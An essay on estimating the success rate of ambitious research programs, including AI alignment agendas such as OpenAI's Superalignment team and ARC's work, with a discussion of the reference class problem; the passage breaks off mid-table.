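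The choice of which measure to substitute for success can matter a lot. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other young clean-technology companies, 1,287 firms in all. After adjustment for age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment, ARPA-E's start-ups patented at about twice the rate of similar companies, but they were not measurably better at surviving, raising venture capital, or reaching a sale or stock market listing.

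Goldstein and colleagues had only 25 funded start-ups in their sample, so they could easily have missed a real business advantage. The estimated effect on venture capital ranged from a reduction of about 30% to a fivefold increase. The rejected applicants did clearly worse than the funded ones, even though ARPA-E had publicly encouraged their proposals. The researchers could not tell whether the money had helped the winners or ARPA-E had picked better companies.

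If ARPA-E's staff are good at picking companies, its success rate applies only to proposals that similar staff would select. If the companies succeeded because of the agency's money and advice, the rate applies only to programs that receive similar help. An alignment agenda that has just won a competitive grant may deserve a higher prior than one that has only been proposed, but we can't tell from this study how much higher.

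### Megaprojects that miss their targets

The lowest well-known success rate for ambitious projects, 0.5%, comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 large projects, which he and Dan Gardner describe in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). About 48% of the projects finished at or under budget, 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits.

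Flyvbjerg's 0.5% figure is a good measure of how unreliable the original plans were, but most of the other 99.5% were not failures in the sense that matters for a moonshot. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost about fifteen times its first budget, yet hardly anyone thinks Sydney would be better off without it. Apollo and the Manhattan Project also cost far more than their early estimates, so both would fail Flyvbjerg's test. A forecaster who used 0.5% as the base rate for moonshots would be counting the two most famous ones as failures.

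Final costs are available mainly for finished projects, so the database is of little use for estimating how often builders give up. It applies a very strict test of success to a sample that probably leaves out many complete failures.

One part of the test, finishing on time, does carry over to alignment. A bridge that opens five years late is still useful, but research on controlling superhuman AI may be of little use if it arrives after superhuman AI. The Alignment Research Center's agenda has such a deadline. When estimating the odds of such a program, a forecaster should ignore most cost overruns but count a serious delay as a possible failure.

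### Open problems before 2026

Open problems are in some ways easier to score than programs. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and the researcher doesn't have to find every failed attempt, because the unsolved problems on the list already count as failures.

AI Impacts collected mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia, recorded when they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which accounts for the conjectures that were still open, to fit a curve on which half remain unsolved after 117 years. The annual success rate is therefore about 0.6%, which gives a conjecture roughly a 6% chance of being settled within ten years and a 16% chance within thirty.

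Wikipedia's editors chose the conjectures long after most of them had appeared, so the list is not an inception cohort. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. But hard problems attract attention because they resist solution, which would make the estimate too low for conjectures in general. The smooth curve may also be partly an artefact of forgetting. If easy problems are solved first, the annual rate should decline as a group of conjectures ages, but if people forget the old unsolved ones, that decline would be hard to see.

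A list that somebody fixed in advance avoids most of these problems. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale published 18 problems for the next century. Here is how they stand, with problems that have only partial solutions still counted as open:

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Settled by people | Existence of the Lorenz attractor (2002), Poincaré conjecture (2003), fast average-case solution of polynomial equations (2017) |
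| Settled by AI | Jacobian conjecture (July 2026), Riemann hypothesis and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming (both November 2026) |
| Counted as open, with important partial results | Relative equilibria in celestial mechanics, the closing lemma, one-dimensional dynamics, centralizers of diffeomorphisms |
| Counted as open | P vs NP, integer zeros of polynomials, Diophantine curves, points on a sphere, dynamics in economic theory, Hilbert's sixteenth problem, Navier-Stokes equations, limits of intelligence |

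From 1998 to the end of 2025, people fully settled three of the 18 problems. The other 15 were open for all 28 years, and the three solved ones were open for a combined 28 years or so, for a total of about 448 problem-years. Three solutions in that time is an annual rate of about 0.7% per problem, very close to the rate for the Wikipedia conjectures.

The closeness is partly luck, because with only three solutions the data fit any rate from about 0.1% to 2% a year. Counting the four problems with important partial results as settled would raise the share settled before 2026 from 17% to 39%. Two of Smale's problems, on economic theory and the limits of intelligence, have no definite endpoint and might never count as solved. Leaving them out raises the annual rate to nearly 0.8%.

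The Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, give a similar rate. Mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the end of 2025, or about 0.6% of the list per year. Four of the seven are also on Smale's list, including the solved one, so this rate adds little new evidence.

### How AI changed the annual rate

AI then settled three of Smale's problems in five months, as many as people had settled in the previous 28 years. In July 2026 it settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be reversed by another one. In November it settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. That month it also found an algorithm for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) whose number of steps does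 not grow with the number of digits in the input.

How large the increase looks depends on where the forecaster starts counting:

| Period | Problems settled | Problem-years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2025 | 3 | 448 | 0.7% |
| January 2023 to early December 2026 | 3 | 58 | 5% |
| January to early December 2026 | 3 | 13.4 | 22% |
| July to early December 2026 | 3 | 6 | 50% |

The last row is misleading because it starts counting in the month of the first success, which is much like picking a program after learning that it worked. Starting in January 2023 errs in the other direction because it includes years when AI could not do serious research mathematics. The calendar year 2026 is a reasonable compromise, but three solutions are so few that they fit any annual rate from roughly 5% to 65%. Any further solutions among the problems counted as open would raise these figures.

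Even so, chance is a poor explanation. If the old rate had still held in 2026 and the problems were independent, the chance of three or more solutions would have been about 1 in 9,000. The exact figure is open to objection because, although Smale fixed the problems in advance, his list may attract attention now precisely because AI did well on it. That has little effect on the conclusion, since the Riemann hypothesis would appear on almost any list of great problems from the 1990s.

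The new rate will fall if AI runs out of problems it can solve, and it could keep rising if AI improves fast enough. Either way, the chance that somebody solves a problem in a given year now depends much more on which year it is than on how long the problem has been open. This contradicts the usual assumption that today's unfinished cases will fare like earlier ones of the same age.

A base rate from before 2026 still correctly describes what people achieved without much help from AI, but it is probably too low for the next ten years on problems that resemble Smale's. A problem has about a 7% chance of being solved in ten years if the rate is 0.7% a year, and a 40% chance if the rate is 5% a year.

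AI should change some base rates more than others. It can try a great many proofs because wrong ones are comparatively easy to detect, often by computer. Parts of the Alignment Research Center's agenda are similar, since it seeks mathematical explanations of how networks behave. But nobody has a comparable test for whether a superhuman AI will stay safe in new situations. Better technology also does little for a program that ends because it loses its funding, as many of the defence programs did.

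AI can speed up alignment research while also shortening the time available for it. Suppose a problem once had a 0.6% chance of being solved each year and a deadline thirty years away, for a total chance of about 16.5%. If AI raises the annual chance tenfold, to 6%, but brings the deadline forward to three years from now, the total is about 17%. A forecaster who updates the annual chance but keeps the old deadline would estimate 84%.

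### Counting AI's failed attempts

Smale's list shows how often problems get solved, but not how often attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many earlier attempts by AI on the Riemann hypothesis failed. Forecasters also need the success rate of attempts, since an alignment agenda is more like one attempt on a problem than the problem itself.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and they are a useful test. Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, which is useful but different from solving the problems.

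More genuine solutions soon followed, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped keep a public record of them. Tao warned that the record can't be used to calculate a success rate because people rarely report failed attempts. He also said that the problems vary enormously in difficulty, and that some had stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. In early 2026 he estimated that the true success rate of AI tools on these problems was only one or two percent.

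*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports one systematic trial that includes the failed attempts. The researchers ran an AI system on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site marked as open. An automatic check discarded most of the answers, and human experts graded 200 of the rest. They found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős clearly had not meant. Of the 13 good answers, 8 were already in the literature and 5 appeared to be new.

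| What a reader counts | Successes | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good answers | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| Answers that the experts graded | 13 | 200 | 6.5% |
| All the problems tried | 13 | 700 | 1.9% |
| All the problems tried, new solutions only | 5 | 700 | 0.7% |

Someone who heard only about the 13 good answers could easily conclude that the system solved every problem it tried. The trial tested one system at the start of 2026, and AI has since settled far harder problems, so the 0.7% figure is surely out of date as a measure of ability. It is still a good measure of how misleading a count of successes can be when the number of attempts is not reported.

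Mathematics can also progress rapidly with a low success rate per attempt, because AI makes it easy to try many more times. Alignment agendas still take people years, so their funders get far fewer attempts unless AI can do most of that research too.

### The counts side by side

The table lists the main counts. The first seven rows give the share of programs or projects that succeeded, the next three give rates per year, and the last gives the share of problems that one AI system solved.

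| List and period | What counts as success | Rate | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 US weapons programs begun 1965–2009 (McNicol) | Not cancelled | 81% | Starts after the riskiest stage |
| 18 DARPA programs begun about 1991 (Richardson and colleagues) | The military adopted a product | 67% | Small sample from an unusual year |
| The same 18 programs | A disruptive product | 0% | Ten years may be too short |
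| 175 Rapid Innovation projects begun in 2011 (GAO) | Later funding from military users | 50% | Officials' estimate of likely adoption |
| ARPA-E projects, first six years (National Academies) | Follow-on funding | 25% | Not the agency's real goal |
| The same ARPA-E projects | Transformed energy technology | 0% | Far too early to judge |
| Over 16,000 large projects (Flyvbjerg and Gardner) | On budget, on time, with full benefits | 0.5% | Useful projects count as failures |
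| Conjectures on Wikipedia, to 2020 (Bergal) | Resolved | 0.6% a year | Editors chose them with hindsight |
| Smale's 18 problems, 1998–2025 | Full solution | 0.7% a year | Only three solutions |
| Smale's 15 remaining problems, 2026 | Full solution | 22% a year | Only three solutions, and a changing rate |
| 700 Erdős problems, early 2026 (Feng and colleagues) | New solution by AI | 0.7% | One system, since overtaken |

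The two pairs of rows about the same programs are the most useful for choosing between a prior of 10% and one of 0.1%. DARPA's rate falls from 67% to zero, and ARPA-E's from 25% to zero, when success means a transformative result rather than a useful one. Neither zero is enough to distinguish the two priors. Even if each of the 18 DARPA programs had a 10% chance of a disruptive success, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none. Distinguishing the priors with any confidence would take a few dozen speculative programs, each followed long enough to know whether it reached its original goal.

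## Counting earlier alignment research programs

Earlier alignment agendas are the closest comparison for a new one. They faced the same problem and drew on the same small pool of researchers and funders, so counting them avoids much of the argument over whether alignment resembles weapons development or mathematics. But the field is young, few of its agendas have finished, and even fewer were well funded.

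### Eighteen agendas from 2023

Since 2023 a group of researchers has published a yearly survey of active agendas. The survey is a reasonable sampling frame because each edition predates the outcomes of the agendas it lists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from the first year's list. It moved agendas with no public results that year to a separate section and put those its compilers knew to be inactive in a "graveyard". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work up to the end of November 2025.

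The survey's compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and used only public information. In 2024 they left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. They also started too late to catch agendas that had ended by 2023, so the list over-represents durable ones, much as Kaufman's count of government agencies did.

The 2023 list had 18 entries under the heading of theory. These are the most like moonshots, since many of them tried to solve alignment, or a central part of it, from first principles. Comparing those entries, and the researchers they name, with the 2025 edition gives this rough picture:

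| Status in late 2025 | Number | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Still had its own entry | 4 | The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) explanations of neural networks, natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda, formal models of power-seeking |
| Part of a broader entry | 6 | Open Agency Architecture, provably safe systems, hierarchical agency, measures of optimisation, two programs on cooperation between AI systems |
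| Changed its aim by 2024, no entry in 2025 | 2 | Cognitive emulation, shard theory |
| No entry | 6 | Causal models of agents, boundaries between agents, formal definitions of disempowerment, self-fulfilling predictions, fully mathematical goals, sudden changes in how AI generalises |
| Recorded as reaching its goal | 0 | |

The project on self-fulfilling predictions, which looked for ways to stop an AI from making its forecasts come true by influencing events, is probably the closest to a success. It may have met that narrow theoretical aim, but that would not have done much to make advanced AI safe.

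An agenda with no entry may still be active. The 2025 edition regrouped its entries by type of solution, and it still lists Tom Everitt, a leading researcher on causal models of agents, among Google DeepMind's safety staff. Counting the eight agendas without entries as finished is therefore an approximation. Three of the eight had already dropped out of the main list by the end of 2024.

### Ideas that outlast their names

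*Appendices to the live agendas*, by the same people as the 2023 list, includes a graveyard of 17 ideas that seemed dead. About half of the entries list a successor to the idea. For example, work on limiting an AI's side effects had become work on making AI averse to gaining power.

Some of these ideas came back. The 2023 graveyard included debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge which is right, with a note that it had acquired new names. Google DeepMind published on debate in 2024, and by 2025 debate had its own entry again, with six listed outputs. The 2024 edition reported no public results that year for Anthropic's plan to supervise a model through reasoning it writes out in plain English. A year later, the survey listed 17 outputs on the same basic idea under the name "chain of thought monitoring". A forecaster who counted an agenda as failed after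 one year without public results would have overcounted failures by at least one.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team had an unusually clear goal, so its success should be easy to judge. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced an attempt to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. It defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

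The team lasted about ten months. Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and one said that nobody had specified how to calculate it. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

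The Superalignment program stopped without reaching its goal. The problem it was meant to solve is still open, and somebody else could in principle solve it by mid-2027. Work on a problem can continue after a program ends, as the 2024 edition of the survey shows. It lists OpenAI's automated alignment research as active, with 10 to 50 people, and puts "the name" of the Superalignment team in the graveyard. Research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones also continued. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers were working on it.

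### Three cases that are harder to score

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent years on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason. In December 2020 it announced that research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Few organisations admit failure so plainly, but MIRI had kept much of the work private, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how close it came. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The survey's 2024 graveyard includes MIRI's work on the foundations of agency, with a note that some of the researchers carried on elsewhere. The 2025 edition has an active entry for the same field, so the line of research has continued after MIRI's program ended.

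Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one into simple features, ideally one for each concept. They hoped to find the features behind deception and other misbehaviour. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave the research a lower priority. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the approach that Neel Nanda of DeepMind and others favoured instead, applying lightweight tools to specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole network. But the 2025 survey still lists 44 outputs on sparse features, more than for any other kind of work except attacks on models to find their weaknesses. A forecaster who counts teams would therefore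 record a change of aim, even though the case would still be running if they counted agendas.

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The program grew out of the Open Agency Architecture, which is on the 2023 list. Researchers would use AI to help build a detailed model of the world that people can understand, and people would specify which outcomes are acceptable. A gatekeeper would let an AI act only if the AI could show, by a proof or something close to one, that the action stayed within those limits. The 2025 edition listed this kind of work as active, so it is a censored case. It is also one of the few agendas with funding even roughly on the scale of a moonshot.

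### An agenda that helped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the agenda with the best claim to success. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The 2024 survey estimates that more than 1,000 people work on this and related methods, mostly at AI companies. The methods seem to help. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

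Whether RLHF succeeded depends on the goal. It made AI products follow instructions more reliably, which is a real contribution to safety. But OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that such techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Nothing since has settled that problem, and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was still calling for stronger safeguards (Pachocki 2026, *An Alien Mind*).

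Adding RLHF to the count of finished agendas would be a mistake, even if it met its original aim. People remember it because it worked, and most of the rival agendas from the years when it began are missing from the 2023 list.

### No full success in ten

The eight agendas without entries, Superalignment and MIRI's program make ten finished agendas, none of which fully succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next agenda a 1/12 chance of full success, or about 8%. Including Superalignment and MIRI's program because they are well known is poor sampling, but leaving them out would raise the estimate only to 10%. The sample is so small that adding one remembered success, RLHF, to the ten would nearly double the estimate to 2/13, or about 15%.

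The 8% is a very uncertain figure. If every agenda had the same chance *p* of success, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of seeing no success in ten would be (1 − *p*)^10. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A true success rate of one in four is therefore just within the limit, although it would produce ten failures in a row only about 6% of the time. The table shows what longer runs of failure would establish:

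| Finished agendas, no successes | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper limit | Chance of this record if the true rate is 10% | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 74% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | under 0.01% | 37% |

It would take 29 failures in a row to put the upper limit below 10%, and 299 to put it below 1%. Someone who first thought success rates of 10% and 0.1% equally likely should now give the 10% rate a probability of about 26%, which is a noticeable change but hardly conclusive. The starting assumption still matters more than the data. With Davidson's method, a forecaster who began at 1 in 100 would move only to 1 in 110.

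The ten agendas provide less evidence than ten independent trials would, because several of them had researchers and assumptions in common. One shared assumption was that a mathematical theory of agents would apply to real AI systems. If that assumption is wrong, it could explain several of the failures.

### Why unfinished agendas are not failures

The other ten agendas on the 2023 theory list, including ARC's, were still running in some form in late 2025. Adding all ten to the failures would give no successes in 20 and cut Laplace's estimate to 4.5%, but only by treating unfinished agendas as failed ones.

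Leaving out unfinished agendas produces a count made up mostly of those that ended quickly, because the list is only about two years older than the last survey. Suppose successful agendas take ten years and many failures end within two. Every agenda that finished in the first two years would then be a failure, even if half of the original 18 were going to succeed. On that assumption, the eight finished agendas show only that at most ten of the 18 (56%) will succeed. The Kaplan-Meier method doesn't solve this, because with no observed successes it estimates the chance of success as zero.

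An older cohort would be more informative because a forecaster could trace its agendas for longer. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* is an earlier survey that also recorded the size of some teams and when they began. The graveyards would help to find programs that the surveys of active work missed, though a forecaster couldn't calculate a success rate from them alone.

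### Are the failures a fair test?

An agenda can end for reasons unrelated to its merit, and Superalignment is the obvious example. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more computing power, and that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Organisational trouble is also common. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 as the latest in a long line of departures and disbanded teams.

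Whether to count such endings as failures depends on the forecast. A funder who wants to know whether a new program will reach its goal should count them, since the new program could lose its support in the same way. To estimate whether the idea itself can work, it is better to treat Superalignment as censored in May 2024, which leaves nine failures and an estimate of 9% instead of 8%. Loss of support is also hard to separate from failure of the idea. After the team closed, OpenAI's leaders said they would put much more emphasis on testing current models than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Their view of the research may have been one reason the team was short of computing power, and it might have been right.

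Another objection is that failed agendas leave useful results behind. Many clearly do. Other researchers took up Superalignment's experiments, and shard theory, which began as an account of how values form in people and AI, led to practical work on steering models. These results don't raise the odds of the rare, very large success that defines a moonshot, and a forecaster should count them separately. But they are a good reason to fund research that will probably miss its goal.

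The objection about money is the hardest to answer. The 2024 survey found only $55,000 in publicly announced funding over two years for the agenda on fully mathematical goals, $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda and $1.7 million for ARC's theoretical work. The failure of a one-person project is very weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do, and people disagree about how much effort the field has had in total. Superalignment was supposed to be the large-scale test but never got the promised resources. The small agendas are still a fair comparison for a typical new one, which is also likely to be small. But the count contains no finished case similar in size to a program with Safeguarded AI's budget.

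## Reference class tennis and the problem behind it

People cannot settle the next agenda's odds of success from ten finished agendas, none of which fully succeeded, so they look for comparisons outside the field. They tend to find ones that support what they already thought. In reference class tennis, each side of a dispute answers the other's comparison with one that favours its own conclusion.

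Suppose an optimist and a pessimist are arguing about a proposed alignment program. The optimist first compares it to Apollo, which worked. The comparison assumes that the basic science of alignment is in place and that what remains is mostly effort.

The pessimist replies that few of Apollo's imitators and rivals succeeded. Of the four programs to put people on the Moon that have ended, only Apollo landed anyone there. Two of the three failures lost their political support, so the pessimist assumes an alignment program would be just as exposed to changes of government.

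The pessimist adds that alignment is more like an unproven conjecture, since nobody knows whether a solution is within reach. Before 2026, a well-known conjecture had roughly a 6% chance of being settled within ten years. The pessimist is assuming that alignment is a single problem with an answer experts would recognise, and that the old rate still holds. The optimist could accept the comparison but use the rate since 2023, which gives about 40%.

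The optimist instead says that alignment is ordinary safety engineering, like making aircraft safer, and that engineering programs usually get finished. About 81% of the major American weapons programs that entered engineering development were not canceled. The optimist is assuming that AI failures will be small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, and that today's methods need improving rather than replacing.

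In four moves the odds have gone from 100% to 25%, then 6%, then 81%. Each figure is a correct count, but they count different events, which are a program reaching its goal, anyone solving a problem within ten years, and a government not cancelling a contract. The two players could agree on every figure and still disagree about alignment, because they disagree about whether the basic science exists and whether people will get to learn from mistakes. They would do better to argue about those two questions.

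### Where the term came from

*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, by the pseudonymous writer taw (2009), tried to judge disputed claims by the record of similar ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that many disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis", a phrase he was using by November 2009. His own rule was to look inside the thing itself and reason about causes.

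Another commenter gave the example of meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless, but most carnivorous predators are dangerous, and a bear is both. taw answered, half joking, that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so the second class is even safer than the first. But taw also thought that even a fairly bad reference class beats the best inside view that people can realistically manage. The economist Robin Hanson suggested collecting past disputes, recording what each style of reasoning had implied, and checking which did best, which would be much better evidence than anyone's impression.

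Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of the fault in 2012, in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the defence of hits-based giving. Karnofsky had argued that people could build advanced AI as a tool that works out an answer and displays it, instead of an agent that acts on its own. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is nowhere near the human brain in complexity, and that everyone in the debate had a different favourite comparison. Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred trends like Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

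Yudkowsky named three marks of reference class tennis:

- There are many possible classes, and each player has a different favourite.
- The new case is less like the members of the class than they are like one another, if they form a natural group at all and nobody picked them for having ended the same way.
- A player cites the class to shut down argument, as if "it always happens like that" answered every objection.

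He thought the first plainly applied to the exchange with Karnofsky. He called the second a legitimate point of dispute, and saw only small, forgivable traces of the third. One reader objected that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too, because he had put advanced AI in the class of things that people understand best from their details. The objection is fair, since claiming that a case is unique is also a move in the game. Another worry was that, if tennis is bad reasoning by definition, people can use the label to dismiss a comparison without answering it. Careful forecasters also face many possible classes and poor fits, because both come with the subject, so only the attempt to end the discussion is the forecaster's fault.

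The phrase caught on. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists a 2013 post by Paul Christiano on the "rules and etiquette" of reference class tennis.

### Yudkowsky's test

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard them use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He felt that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He complained that the other uses got undeserved credibility from the good reputation of reference class forecasting, and he suggested that people name the method they are using instead. This is good advice for anyone quoting odds on an agenda, because "the outside view says 1%" might be based on a count of a hundred programs or on a feeling that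 the plan sounds odd.

Yudkowsky predicted that people who took the advice would relabel whatever they were doing as reference class forecasting. To prevent this, he offered a test: if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, not forecasting from a class.

The experiments that support the outside view pass this test easily. *Inside/Outside View* describes a study of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is when they said they had finished similar work. A student's next essay is much like the last one. Yudkowsky argued that nobody has shown the method to work as well when the "class" is a handful of historical events that somebody has chosen.

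A commenter in the same discussion replied that the difference is one of degree. Even someone predicting this year's Christmas shopping from earlier years has to judge that this year is like the others and decide whether to count the last ten years, all of adult life or every year since birth. The commenter agreed that people bend reference classes to suit themselves, but thought they bend every other method too. This seems right, and it means the test can't divide comparisons neatly into good and bad ones, though it can still show how much a new case differs from the ones it is compared with.

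Here it is applied to the three famous successes and to ARC's agenda:

| Feature | Apollo | Manhattan Project | Human Genome Project | ARC's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basic science in place at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full test possible before anyone relied on the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Race with a rival country | Yes | Yes | No | No |
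| Secret | No | Yes | No | No |

The three successes differ from each other on an average of 1.3 features. Apollo differs from each of the other two on one feature, and those two differ from each other on two. ARC's agenda differs from the three successes on four, five and three features, an average of 4. By Yudkowsky's test, anyone who uses these successes to estimate ARC's odds is drawing an analogy.

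Someone who wanted to keep Apollo in the reference class could drop cost and testing from the features compared and add whether the work was due within ten years. It was for Apollo, the Manhattan Project and probably ARC, but not for the Human Genome Project, which had a fifteen-year plan. With these features, the successes differ from one another on 2 features on average and from ARC's agenda on 2.3, so ARC's agenda nearly fits. The test therefore depends on a judgement about which features affect the odds. Secrecy probably matters little, but a missing science could doom even a well-run program. There is no obvious good reason to leave out cost and testing.

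The class of earlier alignment agendas passes the test more easily, partly because it is so varied, ranging from one-person mathematical projects to OpenAI's Superalignment team. This points to a weakness in the test, since a new case fits more easily into a more varied class. An alignment agenda would fit among "all the ambitious things people tried in the twentieth century", but a funder would learn almost nothing from the base rate of that class.

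### Replacing the class with a model

In *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes a different solution. He thinks the outside view is ordinary induction. A forecaster who compares a project with others of similar size, budget and incentives is doing a rough version of regression, the statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several features at once. Armstrong says people playing reference class tennis should remember that the aim is a model with enough variables and data to leave no room for argument about classes.

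An example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Someone who knows why the law holds can work out where it fails, without having to argue about whether a new case fits the pattern. A central bank can safely use GDP as a guide for interest rates because no shoe factory sells enough shoes to shift GDP, so no manager has a reason to fake sales.

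Armstrong is right about where the argument should go, and both the optimist and the pessimist would gain from following the advice. But a model of research success needs data, and alignment has very little. Ten agendas that all fell short give a regression no variation in outcomes to explain. Adding weapons programs and mathematical conjectures would supply successes, but somebody would then have to justify grouping them with alignment agendas. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue more generally that training a statistical model amounts to finding groupings automatically and does not avoid the choice of class.

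Part of Armstrong's argument holds despite the lack of data. *The Outside View isn't magic* accepts comparisons across very different fields when they concern human bias, because the same kind of people are making the mistakes. Planners of dams, textbooks and alignment agendas may all be too optimistic for the same reasons. A forecaster can therefore use evidence from other fields to lower a researcher's own estimate, even when the success rates in those fields don't apply to alignment.

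### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He observed that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In his example, nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit. Both figures can be true, but an Englishman with consumption would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one he used.

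The number of possible reference classes doubles with each yes-or-no feature used to describe a program. If a forecaster lists ten features, each can be included in the definition of the class or left out, so the program belongs to 2^10, or 1,024, different classes. Somebody who wants a high or a low base rate will probably find a class that gives it.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For example, figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis should override those for Englishmen in general and for people with tuberculosis in general. This rule doesn't help when the narrow class has no data and the wider ones conflict. Reichenbach thought the only option then was to learn more about the cases that belong to both wider classes.

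Roth and Tolbert illustrate such a conflict with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the Scouts.

These numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both, and that can only be Alfred. If 12 people had paid, the numbers would leave open whether Alfred was one of them. The slip supports Reichenbach's advice, since a single fact about the overlap settles a question that the three percentages could not. For an alignment agenda, the equivalent would be learning how programs that were both small and theoretical fared, instead of arguing over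 whether size or subject matters more.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of every main interpretation of probability face this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. The classical interpretation assigns equal probability to each possible case, so the result depends on how someone divides up the cases, as Davidson found when he changed the trials from years to months. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, and somebody has to choose which evidence to use. If probability is instead a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, the same event can count as the product of more than one kind of set-up. Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, so a person can simply believe 10%, but anyone who wants past frequencies to constrain that belief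 must choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. An agenda has one chance of success given that it is a research program and another given that it is a small theoretical one, and these do not contradict each other. But a funder can make only one decision about the grant, and Hájek concedes that people still have to choose which probability to act on.

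### How far to narrow a class

Reichenbach's rule leaves open what counts as reliable. As with the Canadian dams, a forecaster has to trade relevance against sample size. Suppose that the true chance for a new agenda is 4%, and a forecaster can use any of these invented classes:

| Class | Cases | True success rate | Error from poor relevance | Typical error from chance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
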